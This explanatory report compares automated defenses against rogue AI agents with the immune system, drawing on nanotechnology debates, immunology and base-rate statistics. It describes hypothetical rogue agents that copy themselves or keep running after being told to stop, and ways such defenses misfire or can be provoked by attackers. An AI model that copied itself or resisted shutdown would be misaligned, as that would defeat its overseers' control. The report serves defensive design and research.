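# Autoimmunity and the immune-system analogy for autonomous AI defense

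## What the analogy claims and where it came from

A counter-rogue defense is an automated system that finds AI agents acting outside human control and blocks, isolates or removes them. Its advocates and critics both compare it to an immune system, and the comparison is partly a warning, because immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect. Suppose a hospital runs such a defense. One night, after a surgeon falls ill, the hospital's scheduling agent starts rebooking operations, opening thousands of patient records, messaging staff and changing database entries. The defense wrongly classifies the agent as rogue and deletes it, and in the morning nobody knows which patient is due in which operating room. The analogy raises the question of whether such mistakes would be frequent or severe enough to outweigh the protection these defenses give.

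An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps. It reads files, runs other programs, sends messages and chooses its next step based on the results, with little or no human help. A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. It might be an agent that has copied itself to another machine without being told to, or one that keeps working after its owner has told it to stop. An agent that steals data because a thief told it to is being used to commit a crime, but it is not rogue in this sense.

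The need for speed pushes such defenses toward acting without human approval. This reasoning is older than AI agents. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006) applied it to microscopic machines that copy themselves. If each copy takes about 100 seconds, one machine becomes a thousand trillion in roughly 90 minutes, after some fifty doublings. A defender who waits ten minutes for permission allows six doublings and then faces 64 machines in place of each one. Software that copies itself raises the same difficulty. But a defense fast enough to catch a spreading rogue agent is also fast enough to delete every copy of the scheduling agent by mistake before anyone notices.

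### Four ways to harm the self

The vocabulary for errors comes partly from statistics. If 1,000 agents run on the hospital's network and 50 are rogue, the base rate (the share of examined cases that are real threats) is 5 percent. If the defense flags 45 of those 50, its sensitivity (the share of real threats it flags) is 90 percent. If it also flags 19 of the 950 harmless agents, its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags) is 2 percent. Some authors instead report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, here 98 percent.

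The other terms come from immunology. The self is whatever a defense should protect or leave alone. In the body, this is the body's own tissue, and on a network, it is the legitimate agents, users and systems. Tolerance refers to the mechanisms that keep an immune system, or a defense modelled on one, from attacking the self. An autoimmune failure occurs when a defense harms the self.

The deletion of the scheduling agent is an example of misidentification, in which the defense mistakes part of the self for a threat. A failure of restraint happens when the checks that should stop a mistaken attack do not work. For example, the hospital's defense might need a technician's approval before it deletes anything, but treat a request as approved if nobody answers within five minutes. A mistaken request sent at three in the morning, while the technician is asleep, would then be approved automatically.

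In a provoked false alarm, an attacker or a threat that resembles the self causes the defense to attack the self. For example, an attacker who wants to cause chaos sends the scheduling agent a message full of commands typical of rogue agents. The agent logs the message, and the defense scans the log and deletes the agent. In an excessive response, the threat is real, but the reaction harms the self more than necessary. For example, a rogue agent is on one laptop in the billing office, and the defense cuts off the network for the whole building, including intensive care.

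One incident can combine several of these, but they need different remedies. A more accurate detector would have saved the scheduling agent on the night of the rebooking, but it would not have helped intensive care, where the alarm was correct.

### Which part of the body stands for which part of the computer

"Immune system" is a loose term for many defense mechanisms. In *Challenges in cybersecurity*, Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, a group of biologists and computer scientists, sort the defenses of vertebrates and computers into the same five layers.

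| Layer | What it does | In the body | In computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Prevents exposure to attacks | Disgust at waste, shunning the sick | Blocking access to blacklisted websites |
| Blockade | Keeps an attack out once exposure has happened | Skin, mucous membranes | Firewalls, passwords |
| Detection | Recognizes an attack that has got in | Receptors on T cells (a type of white blood cell) | Virus scanners, anomaly detection |
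| Alleviation | Reduces the harm an attack causes | Cells that repair tissue | Slowing suspicious programs, reinstalling damaged software |
| Counterattack | Expels or destroys the attacker | Killer T cells, antibodies | Take-down requests for counterfeit websites, content moderation |

Counter-rogue defenses fall mostly in the bottom three rows. The computing examples of counterattack are fairly mild, and a take-down request leaves time for someone to object. A system that deletes agents without anyone's approval would be much closer to the killer T cell. Alleviation deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a defense that slows or isolates a suspect can act within seconds and still leave a person time to reverse a mistake.

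Schrom and colleagues argue that the comparison is instructive because both kinds of defense face a similar problem. Both must remove diverse, constantly changing attackers without excessive waste or damage to the self, neither can know when or where the next attack will come, and both have to protect individuals and whole populations. Although evolution produced one and engineers the other, they argue that software engineering in practice resembles evolution, since programmers tinker, reuse old components, stay compatible with what exists, and seldom start from scratch. Computer scientists have borrowed from immunology since the 1990s to build what they call artificial immune systems.

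The part of the analogy most relevant to autoimmune failure is what the paper calls the sensitivity tradeoff. Most of what enters a body or a computer is harmless (food, email, software updates), and fighting it can do as much harm as letting a dangerous item through. But reducing false positives often means missing more real attacks. The right balance depends on what is at stake. People who use spam filters would rather see some junk than lose a real letter, while the managers of a server full of secrets may accept delays for honest users. Adding layers of defense does not remove the tradeoff, because each layer can also block harmless items. The system as a whole tends to become more sensitive and to stop more innocent traffic.

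Schrom and colleagues describe two ways that vertebrates soften the tradeoff. Checkpoints throughout T cells' lives delete those that respond to the self and those that respond to no invader. A T cell that has detected something must also compete with neighboring regulatory cells for a growth signal before a full response can begin. Based on this competition, they suggest to engineers that a majority vote among several detectors with different sensitivities may beat one well-trained detector. This is a hypothesis, and they leave open which algorithms would reduce both kinds of error at once.

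They also give examples of defenses that work locally but do damage at a larger scale. During a bacterial infection, immune cells release inflammatory signals where the bacteria are. If too many sites are infected, the signals build up in the bloodstream, and the patient can die of septic shock. Likewise, shutting down an infected computer may stop malware from spreading but also disrupt traffic routing across a wider network. In both cases, the response is excessive even though the detector made no error.

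The analogy is imperfect in some ways. Natural selection has favored immune systems that increase lifetime reproduction, with comfort and health in old age having little influence. A hospital needs more from its software than evolution has required of immune systems. Attackers also vary. Schrom and colleagues note that spyware, which needs its host to keep running, resembles a lingering herpesvirus more than Ebola, so a lesson from a given disease may not apply to a given kind of attack.

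Rogue AI makes the analogy harder to apply. Schrom and colleagues were writing about malware and intruders, which mostly come from outside. A rogue agent may be the hospital's own scheduling agent after something has gone wrong with it, running the same code under the same password as the day before. The nearest biological match is probably a tumor rather than a germ. A detector then can't rely on foreignness and has to judge the agent by its behavior, but the innocent scheduling agent also looked suspicious by its behavior when it was busy.

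### Active shields

The worry about machine autoimmunity started with nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler predicted molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He feared that a dangerous type would escape and multiply. He thought walls and isolation could delay this but not prevent it forever, so he proposed "active shields", automated defenses built from nanomachines that would act somewhat like white blood cells.

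Drexler could not describe the threats or the shields in detail, but he argued from precedent that shields were possible. Molecular machines have defended cells against molecular invaders for a billion years, with many failures but enough success to keep life going. Defenders have the advantage of local knowledge and the resources of a whole body. He thought AI systems could likewise control other AI systems, but he based this on how institutions manage to control other institutions rather than on biology.

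Drexler saw keeping humans out of the loop as part of the attraction of autonomous defense. He gave the example of an orbital missile defense that would fire only at massive flights of missiles, whoever had launched them. Because no general would have day-to-day command of it, none could turn it into a weapon. This argument for autonomy is separate from the one about speed, and its drawback is that no general could call the system off when it was wrong.

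He did think hard about reliability. He proposed testing shield designs repeatedly against invented threats in sealed laboratories, then trying the promising ones in Earthlike environments in space. For software in general, he recommended having several programmers solve the same problem independently and letting their programs vote, but he warned that a dozen redundant parts are useless if they share one design error. Voting would reduce a shield's rate of misidentification as long as the programs err on different cases. The laboratory contests would help less, because they measure whether the shield defeats threats. To measure autoimmune failure, somebody would have to include many harmless things in the tests and count how many survive.

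In August 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked an email discussion group whether anyone had studied the feasibility of active shields. Anders Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, replied that immune systems do fairly well against natural invaders, though they use a noticeable amount of energy, and that shields were therefore feasible but unlikely to be perfect. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, agreed that biology gave some hope, but asked what would happen if the parasites were designed instead of evolved. He added that a designed defense might balance a designed attack.

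That question still matters for AI, because evolution has tested immune systems only against evolved germs, which cannot read a description of the defense and plan around it. Sandberg, replying in the same thread (1997), accepted that a defense becomes vulnerable once the enemy knows it, and gave the example of the AIDS virus, which exploits the immune system itself. He proposed designing the defense and then letting it evolve, so that each one is unique. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also objected that people still catch colds even though immune systems are vastly more sophisticated than viruses, and that humanity has survived viruses only because killing every host is a bad strategy for them. Bostrom (1997), in a later message, called this a very good point. If it is right, some of the success that Drexler credited to the defense was due to the attackers' restraint, which a designed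 attacker need not share.

A few days later Yudkowsky (1997), also in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, described what this report calls a provoked false alarm. Sandberg had sketched a body divided into compartments, with detectors in the walls, that would seal off any infected section. Yudkowsky asked whether an attacker could set off the detectors everywhere at once. If sealed sections were easier to attack, the attacker could strip away a layer with each false alarm until little of the defender was left. Sandberg answered that any system with some intelligence would guess the strategy. Yudkowsky agreed, but pointed out that a system that has learned to ignore its detectors in effect has none. Neither of them had built anything, but the dilemma is real. An attacker who can imitate the alarm signal benefits if the defense responds, because the response does damage, and also if it stops responding,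 because it then misses real attacks.

### Joy's objection and Kurzweil's reply

The autoimmunity comparison reached a wide audience in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were too dangerous to pursue without limits. He wrote of Drexler's shield that "nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". He thought shields against robots and engineered organisms would have similar problems, and concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

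Joy's sentence may mean that no engineer can guarantee that a shield will never have an autoimmune failure. That is almost certainly true, but it is also true of smoke alarms, and it doesn't show that people would be better off without the shield. The sentence may instead make the stronger claim that such failures would be frequent or damaging enough to outweigh the protection. Joy's argument needs this claim, but the essay offers very little support for it. Joy names no mechanism that would turn the shield on the biosphere and doesn't estimate how often this would happen. A footnote to the passage argues that under strict liability nobody should develop the technology, because no developer could ever cover the cost of a destroyed biosphere. This argument addresses the size of the loss but not its probability.

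A small chance of destroying the biosphere would be a good reason not to build a shield if runaway replicators did not threaten the same loss. Because they do, the decision depends on how likely each outcome is, and Joy gave no probabilities. His argument is strongest if relinquishment works, because the shield would then add risk with no replicators to defend against. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle disputed this assumption. They argued that attempts to block the research would fail and would slow responsible groups first, leaving the world with the weapons but not the countermeasures. They also quoted Joy's verdict from late 2000 that such a shield looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. This verdict is stronger than the one in his essay, but they report no new evidence for it.

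Kurzweil responded to the autoimmune objection by writing that nobody would argue humans would be better off without an immune system because some of them develop autoimmune diseases. Without one, a person would last only a few weeks. He expected a technological immune system to arise even if nobody planned it, as antivirus software had, through piecemeal responses to each new threat. He took some comfort from that record, since the harm from computer viruses had been only a small fraction of the benefit from computers.

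Kurzweil's argument is a good answer to Joy's claim that "nothing could prevent it", because a defense can be worth having even if it risks autoimmune failure. But the argument doesn't show that any particular new defense would be worth having. The human immune system evolved over a very long time as animals with worse ones died, and a species can survive losing the individuals whose immune systems attack them. A newly built shield has no such history, and if a planet's only shield attacked it, there would be no other planet left to survive. The antivirus comparison also uses the wrong measure, because Kurzweil weighed the damage done by viruses against the benefits of computing, when answering Joy requires considering the damage done by antivirus programs.

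A more practical disagreement was over whether the defenders should be able to copy themselves. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, proposed surveillance plus factories placed in advance to produce non-replicating defenders. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) thought this would work in the early stages but that a static defense would eventually lose to more intelligent attackers, as he believed biology had "learned". The choice matters a great deal for autoimmune failure, because a mistaken defender that can copy itself may spread its mistake as fast as the threat it was built to fight, while one that cannot does limited harm.

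Mistakes by counter-rogue defenses are often easier to undo than those of a planetary shield. A hospital can often restore a deleted scheduling agent from a backup, so the disruption may be brief, though it could still be dangerous depending on what the agent was doing. Schrom and colleagues observe that economic and logistical pressures push computing toward standardization, whereas biological defenses vary from one host to the next. Standardization makes mistakes more serious because, if thousands of hospitals run the same defense, one faulty update can delete the same agent in all of them on the same night.

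Kurzweil defended the idea of a nanotechnology immune system, but in the same essay he wrote that no purely technical strategy would work against a hostile AI more intelligent than its defenders, because it would always find a way around their measures. Drexler hoped that AI systems could control other AI systems, which suggests the opposite conclusion, at least when the defending system is as capable as the agents it polices.

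## Evidence from biology on how immune systems spare or attack the body

Joy warned that a shield could develop autoimmune problems, but he didn't describe a mechanism or say how often they would occur. Medicine has evidence on both for the human body. Immunologists have identified many of the checks that keep immune cells from attacking healthy tissue, and for several of these checks, they have seen what happens to people or mice born without the check.

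### How the body tests its T cells

Much of this work concerns T cells. Helper T cells alert other immune cells to an invader, while killer T cells destroy infected cells and sometimes tumor cells. A T cell detects its targets with its receptor, a surface protein that binds only certain molecular shapes. The receptor binds a short fragment of protein displayed on another cell's surface, rather than a whole virus. Healthy cells constantly display fragments of their own proteins, and infected cells also display fragments of the virus, so the fragments on a cell's surface reflect what is happening inside it.

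The body makes these receptors by combining gene segments at random. In theory this could yield more than a thousand trillion different receptors, according to the Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025). With so many possibilities, some T cell will probably fit a virus that no human has met before. Schrom and colleagues point out that the randomness also makes it hard for an evolving parasite to anticipate which of its fragments a given host will detect. But the same process also produces receptors that fit the body's own proteins.

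Young T cells mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone. Cells there display the body's proteins to them, and T cells that bind these too strongly die, a process called negative selection. Negative selection in the thymus can only test T cells against proteins present there, but most organs make proteins that other organs do not. A gene called AIRE reduces this problem by helping certain thymus cells produce thousands of proteins that normally belong to other organs, as *Lymphopenia-Induced Proliferation in Aire-Deficient Mice Helps to Explain Their Autoimmunity* describes. One of them is insulin, which the body otherwise makes in the pancreas. A T cell that would attack insulin-producing cells can therefore die before it reaches them.

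Some self-reactive T cells still get out, but they face further checks in the rest of the body. One is co-stimulation. To respond for the first time, a T cell needs both a match at its receptor and a second signal through a different surface protein, CD28. This second signal comes mainly from dendritic cells, immune cells that collect protein fragments and display them to T cells. Dendritic cells give the signal strongly only after they have picked up signs of infection or injury. A T cell that gets a match without the second signal usually doesn't attack and often enters a lasting unresponsive state called anergy.

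Co-stimulation is useful because the match depends on the shape of a molecule, while the second signal depends on what else is happening in the tissue. A T cell that happens to fit insulin will probably meet it in a healthy pancreas, where nothing supplies the second signal.

The body also has regulatory T cells, which suppress other T cells. They hold back attacks on healthy tissue and help calm the immune system once an invader is gone.

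### What happens when a check is missing

A check could exist and still be redundant. The best evidence that these checks are needed comes from people and animals that lack them.

People with two faulty copies of AIRE develop autoimmune polyendocrine syndrome type 1 (APS-1), which usually begins in childhood. *Clinical, genetic, and immunologic features of APS-1 patients from the Middle East* estimates that it affects one in 90,000 to 200,000 people worldwide, but about one in 9,000 Iranian Jews and one in 25,000 Finns. According to *B Cells and Autoantibodies in AIRE Deficiency*, doctors diagnose it when a patient has two of three conditions: parathyroid failure, adrenal failure, and a persistent fungal infection of the skin and mucous membranes. Many patients also develop thyroid disease, type 1 diabetes or ovarian failure.

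*The Many Faces of Aire in Central Tolerance* suggests an explanation for the fungal infection, which looks out of place alongside the damage to glands. Patients make antibodies against interleukin-17 and interleukin-22, two signaling proteins of the immune system, and the infection may be connected to these antibodies. If so, the immune system has disabled part of itself and let a fungus in. An autoimmune failure would then make a defense less sensitive to real threats while also harming the self.

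Evidence from patients alone cannot prove that the fault lies in the thymus, but *The Many Faces of Aire in Central Tolerance* also describes a more direct test in mice. Researchers bred mice whose T cells mostly recognized a protein from hen's eggs, and crossed them with mice that produced this protein the way they produce insulin. The egg protein was therefore one of the offspring's own proteins. In offspring without Aire, negative selection, which removes T cells that recognize the body's own proteins, failed for the egg protein.

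APS-1 still does not isolate the effect of failed negative selection. *Autoimmunity in Primary Immunodeficiency Disorders* notes that AIRE also promotes the production of regulatory T cells, so patients may lose some of both protections. It is also unclear how the escaped T cells become active, since they are rare and the later checks should still apply to them. *Lymphopenia-Induced Proliferation* says that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to this question. It attributes the activation in mice partly to a shortage of T cells, which causes the remaining ones to multiply.

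Immunologists took longer to establish that regulatory T cells exist. They had once proposed "suppressor" T cells, but some of the evidence turned out to be false and most of the field abandoned the idea. Shimon Sakaguchi persisted because of an experiment in which colleagues had removed the thymus from newborn mice. They expected fewer T cells and weaker immunity, but when they operated three days after birth, the mice developed a range of autoimmune diseases. In the early 1980s, Sakaguchi protected such mice by injecting them with mature T cells from genetically identical animals. Some T cells had to be restraining others, and in 1995 he identified them by two proteins on their surface, CD4 and CD25.

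Many researchers remained skeptical until genetic evidence came from scurfy mice, a strain that appeared by chance in a Tennessee laboratory in the 1940s. Half the males had scaly skin and hugely enlarged spleens and lived only a few weeks, because their T cells were destroying their organs. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell narrowed the mutation to a region with 20 possible genes and found it in one they named Foxp3. In 2001 they reported that mutations in the human version cause IPEX, a rare autoimmune disease of boys. Two years later, Sakaguchi and others showed that the gene controls the development of regulatory T cells. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for this work.

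In mice, losing Foxp3 seems to be much worse than losing Aire. Scurfy males die within weeks, while Aire-deficient mice have milder disease than human APS-1 patients. The comparison is rough because a thymus without Aire still deletes many self-reactive cells. But it suggests that even a good test before cells are released isn't enough, and that healthy animals depend on continuous suppression of cells that passed it.

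Cancer treatment provides evidence from adults whose immune systems developed normally. T cells carry two molecular brakes, CTLA-4 and PD-1. CTLA-4 weakens the second signal by competing with CD28 for the same partner molecules, while PD-1 restrains T cells that are already active. Both can protect tumors, so several cancer drugs block them. *Combined Nivolumab and Ipilimumab or Monotherapy in Untreated Melanoma* (Larkin et al., 2015) compared two of these drugs, alone and together, in 945 patients with advanced skin cancer. Severe side effects that doctors attributed to the treatment occurred in 16 percent of patients who received nivolumab, which blocks PD-1, 27 percent of those who received ipilimumab, which blocks CTLA-4, and 55 percent of those who received both.

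Some of these side effects may not have been autoimmune, so the percentages are not exact rates of autoimmune failure. But inflammation of the gut and liver was common among them, as one would expect if T cells were attacking healthy organs. The trial also did not show a simple tradeoff between catching threats and sparing the self. Nivolumab caused fewer severe side effects than ipilimumab, yet it shrank tumors in 44 percent of patients, compared with 19 percent for ipilimumab. Combining the two drugs raised the response rate to 58 percent, but severe side effects were more than three times as common as with nivolumab alone.

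### When a virus resembles the body

Even healthy immune checks may fail if a germ resembles part of the body. The best-studied candidate for a disease triggered this way is multiple sclerosis (MS), in which immune cells damage myelin, the insulating sheath around nerve fibers in the brain and spinal cord. Researchers had long suspected that the Epstein-Barr virus (EBV), the usual cause of glandular fever, triggers MS. But most adults carry EBV, so it was hard to find enough uninfected people for a comparison.

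Bjornevik, Cortese and colleagues (2022) studied over 10 million young members of the US military in *Longitudinal analysis reveals high prevalence of Epstein-Barr virus associated with multiple sclerosis*. Doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis (MS) in 955 of them while they served. The risk of MS increased 32-fold after infection with Epstein-Barr virus (EBV), but did not increase after infection with cytomegalovirus, which spreads in a similar way. A blood marker of nerve damage also rose only after EBV infection.

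The military had taken blood samples at regular intervals, so the researchers could look for the virus in samples from before the illness. *Infection with Epstein Barr virus increases risk of multiple sclerosis* (Barnes, 2022) reports that they compared 801 of the MS cases with similar people without MS, and that all but one of the 801 had been infected. The figure of 32 must be imprecise because there was only one uninfected case. Still, it would take a very large hidden difference between the groups to produce an effect of this size, and the order of events makes it less likely that early MS leads to the infection. EBV infection is clearly not enough by itself to cause MS, since fewer than one in 10,000 members of the cohort were diagnosed with MS while they served.

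Lanz, Brewer and colleagues (2022), in *Clonally expanded B cells in multiple sclerosis bind EBV EBNA1 and GlialCAM*, offer a possible mechanism by which Epstein-Barr virus (EBV) could contribute to multiple sclerosis (MS). They collected B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, from the spinal fluid of nine MS patients and reproduced 148 of the antibodies in the laboratory. One bound to both EBNA1, a protein of the virus, and GlialCAM, a protein made by supporting cells in the brain. Each protein contains a short stretch that resembles the other's, a similarity called molecular mimicry.

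B cells mutate as they multiply, and the ones that bind their target best multiply most, which normally makes the immune system's detectors more accurate. This antibody's original form already bound the viral protein almost as well as the mature form did. The mutations mainly strengthened its binding to the brain protein GlialCAM, by a factor of ten or more, until it bound GlialCAM more tightly than the viral protein.

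Lanz and colleagues also found that the antibody bound a fragment of GlialCAM about 50 times more strongly when the fragment carried a phosphate group at one position. Cells add such groups after making a protein, and different tissues may add them differently. Immune cells may therefore never have encountered the brain's version of the protein during their testing, which could be one reason tolerance fails.

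There are good reasons to doubt that mimicry explains most of MS. Lanz and colleagues found antibodies that bind both proteins in only 20 to 25 percent of patients. Mice they immunized with the viral fragment became more severely paralyzed than other mice, but the researchers had induced the disease itself with a fragment of a myelin protein. *Multiple sclerosis* (Klotz, Wattjes and Kuhlmann, 2026) reviews newer work on T cells that respond to both EBNA1 and anoctamin-2, another protein in the nervous system. About 57 percent of untreated patients had T cells specific for anoctamin-2. In mice, these cells made brain inflammation worse but could not start it alone.

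*Molecular mimicry revisited* describes an earlier case of mimicry that also calls for caution. Researchers found that a hepatitis B protein resembled a myelin protein, and rabbits injected with a fragment of the viral protein developed damage similar to an animal form of MS. But nobody has since shown that natural hepatitis B infection causes MS. The evidence that EBV contributes to MS is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does so through mimicry.

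EBV may also interfere with the body's checks. A B cell that has taken up a protein normally dies unless a helper T cell sends it a further signal. Klotz and colleagues describe research in which a viral protein called LAMP1 replaced this signal, so that B cells survived without the T cell's help and could then activate T cells against the brain. This is arguably more worrying for engineers than mimicry, because requiring a second signal offers little protection if an attacker can supply that signal too.

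### Responses that do more harm than the threat

The immune system can also do great damage when it identifies a threat correctly, as in septic shock. Once inflammatory signals spread through the bloodstream, blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure collapses, and organs begin to fail. Schrom and colleagues describe the mammalian immune system as prone to overproducing these signals, and link such errors to sudden changes in the risk of attack, which evolution could not calibrate for. Drugs that block individual inflammatory signals have mostly failed to save sepsis patients in large trials, perhaps partly because the patients still have an infection to fight.

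An extreme immune reaction can happen without an infection, as happened in London in March 2006 after six healthy men received an experimental antibody called TGN1412. Its developer hoped it would treat autoimmune diseases and a form of leukemia. The antibody stimulated CD28 so strongly that T cells could respond even if their receptors hadn't matched a target. In animals, similar drugs had mainly expanded regulatory T cells, so the developer expected TGN1412 to calm the immune system.

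Suntharalingam and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* that within 90 minutes, inflammatory signals surged through the men's blood and they developed headaches, nausea, fever and low blood pressure. Within about 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They survived after intensive care.

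The dose of TGN1412 was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. Later research traced much of the difference to a group of memory T cells that carry CD28 in humans but have lost it in the monkeys used for the safety tests, so the test animals lacked the cells most likely to react. The trial's staff also injected the men about ten minutes apart, so every volunteer had received the drug before anyone understood how the first man was reacting. Longer gaps would have spared some of them.

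### Matzinger's danger theory

In *Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family* (1994), Polly Matzinger, an immunologist at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed that the immune system responds to damage. She argued that immunologists were wrong to explain tolerance as a way of telling self from nonself, because the immune system leaves a great deal of foreign material alone, including food, gut bacteria and a fetus with half of its genes from the father. Cells release alarm signals when they are injured or die violently, but not when they die in the normal, orderly way. These signals activate dendritic cells, which then give T cells their second signal. On this view, a T cell that matches the self is mostly harmless as long as the tissue around it is healthy.

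In 1989, the immunologist Charles Janeway had proposed a rival explanation, that the second signal depends on detecting microbes. He predicted that immune cells would have receptors for molecules that are common in microbes and absent from the body. Researchers later found such receptors, and some of them set off a response to bacterial molecules even when no tissue has been injured. Defenders of the danger theory reply that some of the same receptors also respond to molecules from damaged cells. The two explanations are largely compatible, and the second signal probably depends on detecting both microbes and damaged cells.

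Other objections are harder to answer. Bruises and broken bones are common but very rarely lead to autoimmune disease. Matzinger can answer that the thymus has already deleted most of the T cells that would respond, but she would then be conceding that screening against the self prevents much of the autoimmunity, as APS-1 also suggests. Critics also complain that "danger" is too loosely defined. If every immune response counts as proof that a danger signal was present, no experiment could refute the theory.

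Even if the theory is incomplete as biology, it is attractive for a counter-rogue defense because deleted records or blocked accounts are signs that something is wrong, while foreignness is a poor guide to rogue agents. But a defense that waits for damage must allow some before it acts. It could also detect real damage and blame the wrong agent, for example if someone else corrupts the hospital's database while the scheduling agent is using it.

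### How common autoimmune disease is, and why it persists

The largest recent estimate comes from *Incidence, prevalence, and co-occurrence of autoimmune disorders over time* (Conrad, Misra and colleagues, 2023), which used the health records of 22 million people in the UK. The 19 autoimmune diseases it counted affected 10.2 percent of the population between 2000 and 2019 (13.1 percent of women and 7.4 percent of men). The rate of first autoimmune diagnoses rose by only about 4 percent over those two decades, so the data do not support calling autoimmune disease an epidemic.

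Newer estimates are lower. Abend, He and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States*, estimated that 4.6 percent of Americans, or just over 15 million people, have an autoimmune disease, even though they included 105 diseases. *Sex-specific and regional differences in the prevalence of diagnosed autoimmune diseases* found that 8.6 percent of people with statutory health insurance in Germany had a diagnosed autoimmune disease in 2022, based on 31 diseases.

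The longest list could produce the lowest figure because rare diseases add few patients and the count depends heavily on how a case is defined. Abend and colleagues counted someone as having a disease only if the records showed the diagnosis twice, at least 30 days apart. American doctors often enter a provisional diagnosis so that an insurer will pay for a test, and in a check on six diseases, accepting a single entry would have inflated the number of cases by 41 percent on average. Researchers also disagree about which diseases are autoimmune. Overall, roughly one in twenty to one in ten people in these countries have a diagnosed autoimmune disease.

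Natural selection has left so much autoimmune disease in place partly because many of these diseases begin too late to have much effect on reproduction. The average age at diagnosis in the UK study was 54, when most people have already had any children they will have. But this can't be the whole explanation, because type 1 diabetes often begins in childhood.

Infection probably explains more of the immune system's tendency to attack the body. Schrom and colleagues cite experiments on a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which evolved defenses that otherwise reduce its fitness when infections were deadly, but not when they were widespread and mild. For most of human history, infections killed many people before they could have children. People whose immune systems were quick to attack, and sometimes attacked the body, could leave more descendants than people whose immune systems were slower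 to attack. Schrom and colleagues add that medicine and hygiene have since reduced the danger of infection faster than treatments for autoimmune disease have improved. An immune response that suited earlier humans may therefore be too aggressive for people with vaccines and antibiotics.

It may also be impossible to remove the harmful parts of the immune system without losing useful ones. The strongest known genetic risk factor for multiple sclerosis is HLA-DR15, a variant of a molecule that displays protein fragments on the surface of cells. Klotz and colleagues describe evidence that it displays fragments of Epstein-Barr virus that resemble myelin. Displaying viral fragments is part of the molecule's normal function, but in this case it may help cause the disease.

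The rarest and most severe autoimmune diseases persist because healthy carriers pass on the mutations that cause them. People with one faulty copy of AIRE are usually healthy because their other copy works, and the same is true of female mice with one copy of the scurfy mutation. Selection acts mainly on the few offspring who lack a working copy.

### What engineers can learn from these diseases

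These diseases are most useful as evidence about which checks a defense needs. APS-1 shows why detectors should be tested against a broad sample of the self, and the phosphate group on GlialCAM suggests how even a broad sample can miss something. If the hospital's engineers train their defense on three months of normal activity in which no surgeon fell ill, the defense has never seen the scheduling agent rebook a whole day of operations, and it may treat the first such rebooking as an attack. More data would help, but some legitimate behavior will always be missing. The scurfy mice are a reason to add a check that works at the moment of attack, after the defense has decided that the agent is rogue.

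That later check needs to rely on evidence the detector did not use. If the detector flags the scheduling agent for its unusual messages, a second program that reads the same messages will probably make the same mistake. A report from the operating rooms that patients are missing from the schedule would be better evidence, if an attacker could not easily fake it. LAMP1 and TGN1412 both show the serious harm that can result when something other than the normal source triggers the second signal.

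Much of what immunologists know about regulatory T cells comes from animals that lacked them. Engineers can also use this method by switching off one safeguard at a time in a simulated hospital and counting how many harmless agents the defense deletes. They can repeat the test thousands of times without hurting anyone, so software is easier to study this way than the immune system.

But engineers can infer almost nothing from rates of human disease about the error rates they should expect. The 10.2 percent figure is the share of people with a diagnosis, not a false positive rate. The trillions of cells in an immune system meet the body's own proteins throughout life, and nobody knows how many of those encounters go wrong without causing illness. The body can also replace most of the cells it kills by mistake, while a hospital that loses its scheduling agent may not have another.

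The self can also change faster among a hospital's agents than in a human body. A person's proteins stay largely the same from childhood to old age, so the thymus tests T cells against roughly the same proteins they will meet later. A hospital might replace half of its agents in a year. Its defense could then go from a very low false positive rate in January to a high one by June, even if the defense itself did not change.

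## The mathematics of detection errors and their costs

The harm done by a given false positive rate depends on how rare rogue agents are. Suppose a defense watches 1,000,000 agents, of which 100 are rogue, so the base rate is 0.01 percent. Its detector has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 99 of the 100 rogue agents and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1 percent, are correct.

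The hospital network described earlier had a less accurate detector, yet 45 of its 64 alarms, or 70 percent, were correct. The difference comes from the base rate, which was one rogue agent in 20 on that network and is one in 10,000 here.

### Why most alarms about rare threats are wrong

The general formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, then

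share of alarms that are correct = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The top of the fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen agent is rogue and gets flagged. The bottom adds the chance that it is legitimate and gets flagged. When rogues are rare, the result depends mostly on the false positive rate. Raising the sensitivity in the example to 100 percent adds only one correct alarm. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01 percent cuts the wrong alarms to about 100, so half of all alarms are correct. For nine alarms in ten to be correct, the detector could flag only about one legitimate agent in 90,000. A proposal called the Agent-Native Immune System allows a false positive rate of 1 to 5 percent. At 5 percent, the detector would flag about 50,000 legitimate agents.

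The detector is still informative. An alarm raises the chance that an agent is rogue from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and only one rogue remains among the 989,902 agents the detector did not flag. It would be useful for choosing which agents to examine more closely, but a poor basis for deleting them if mistakes do serious harm.

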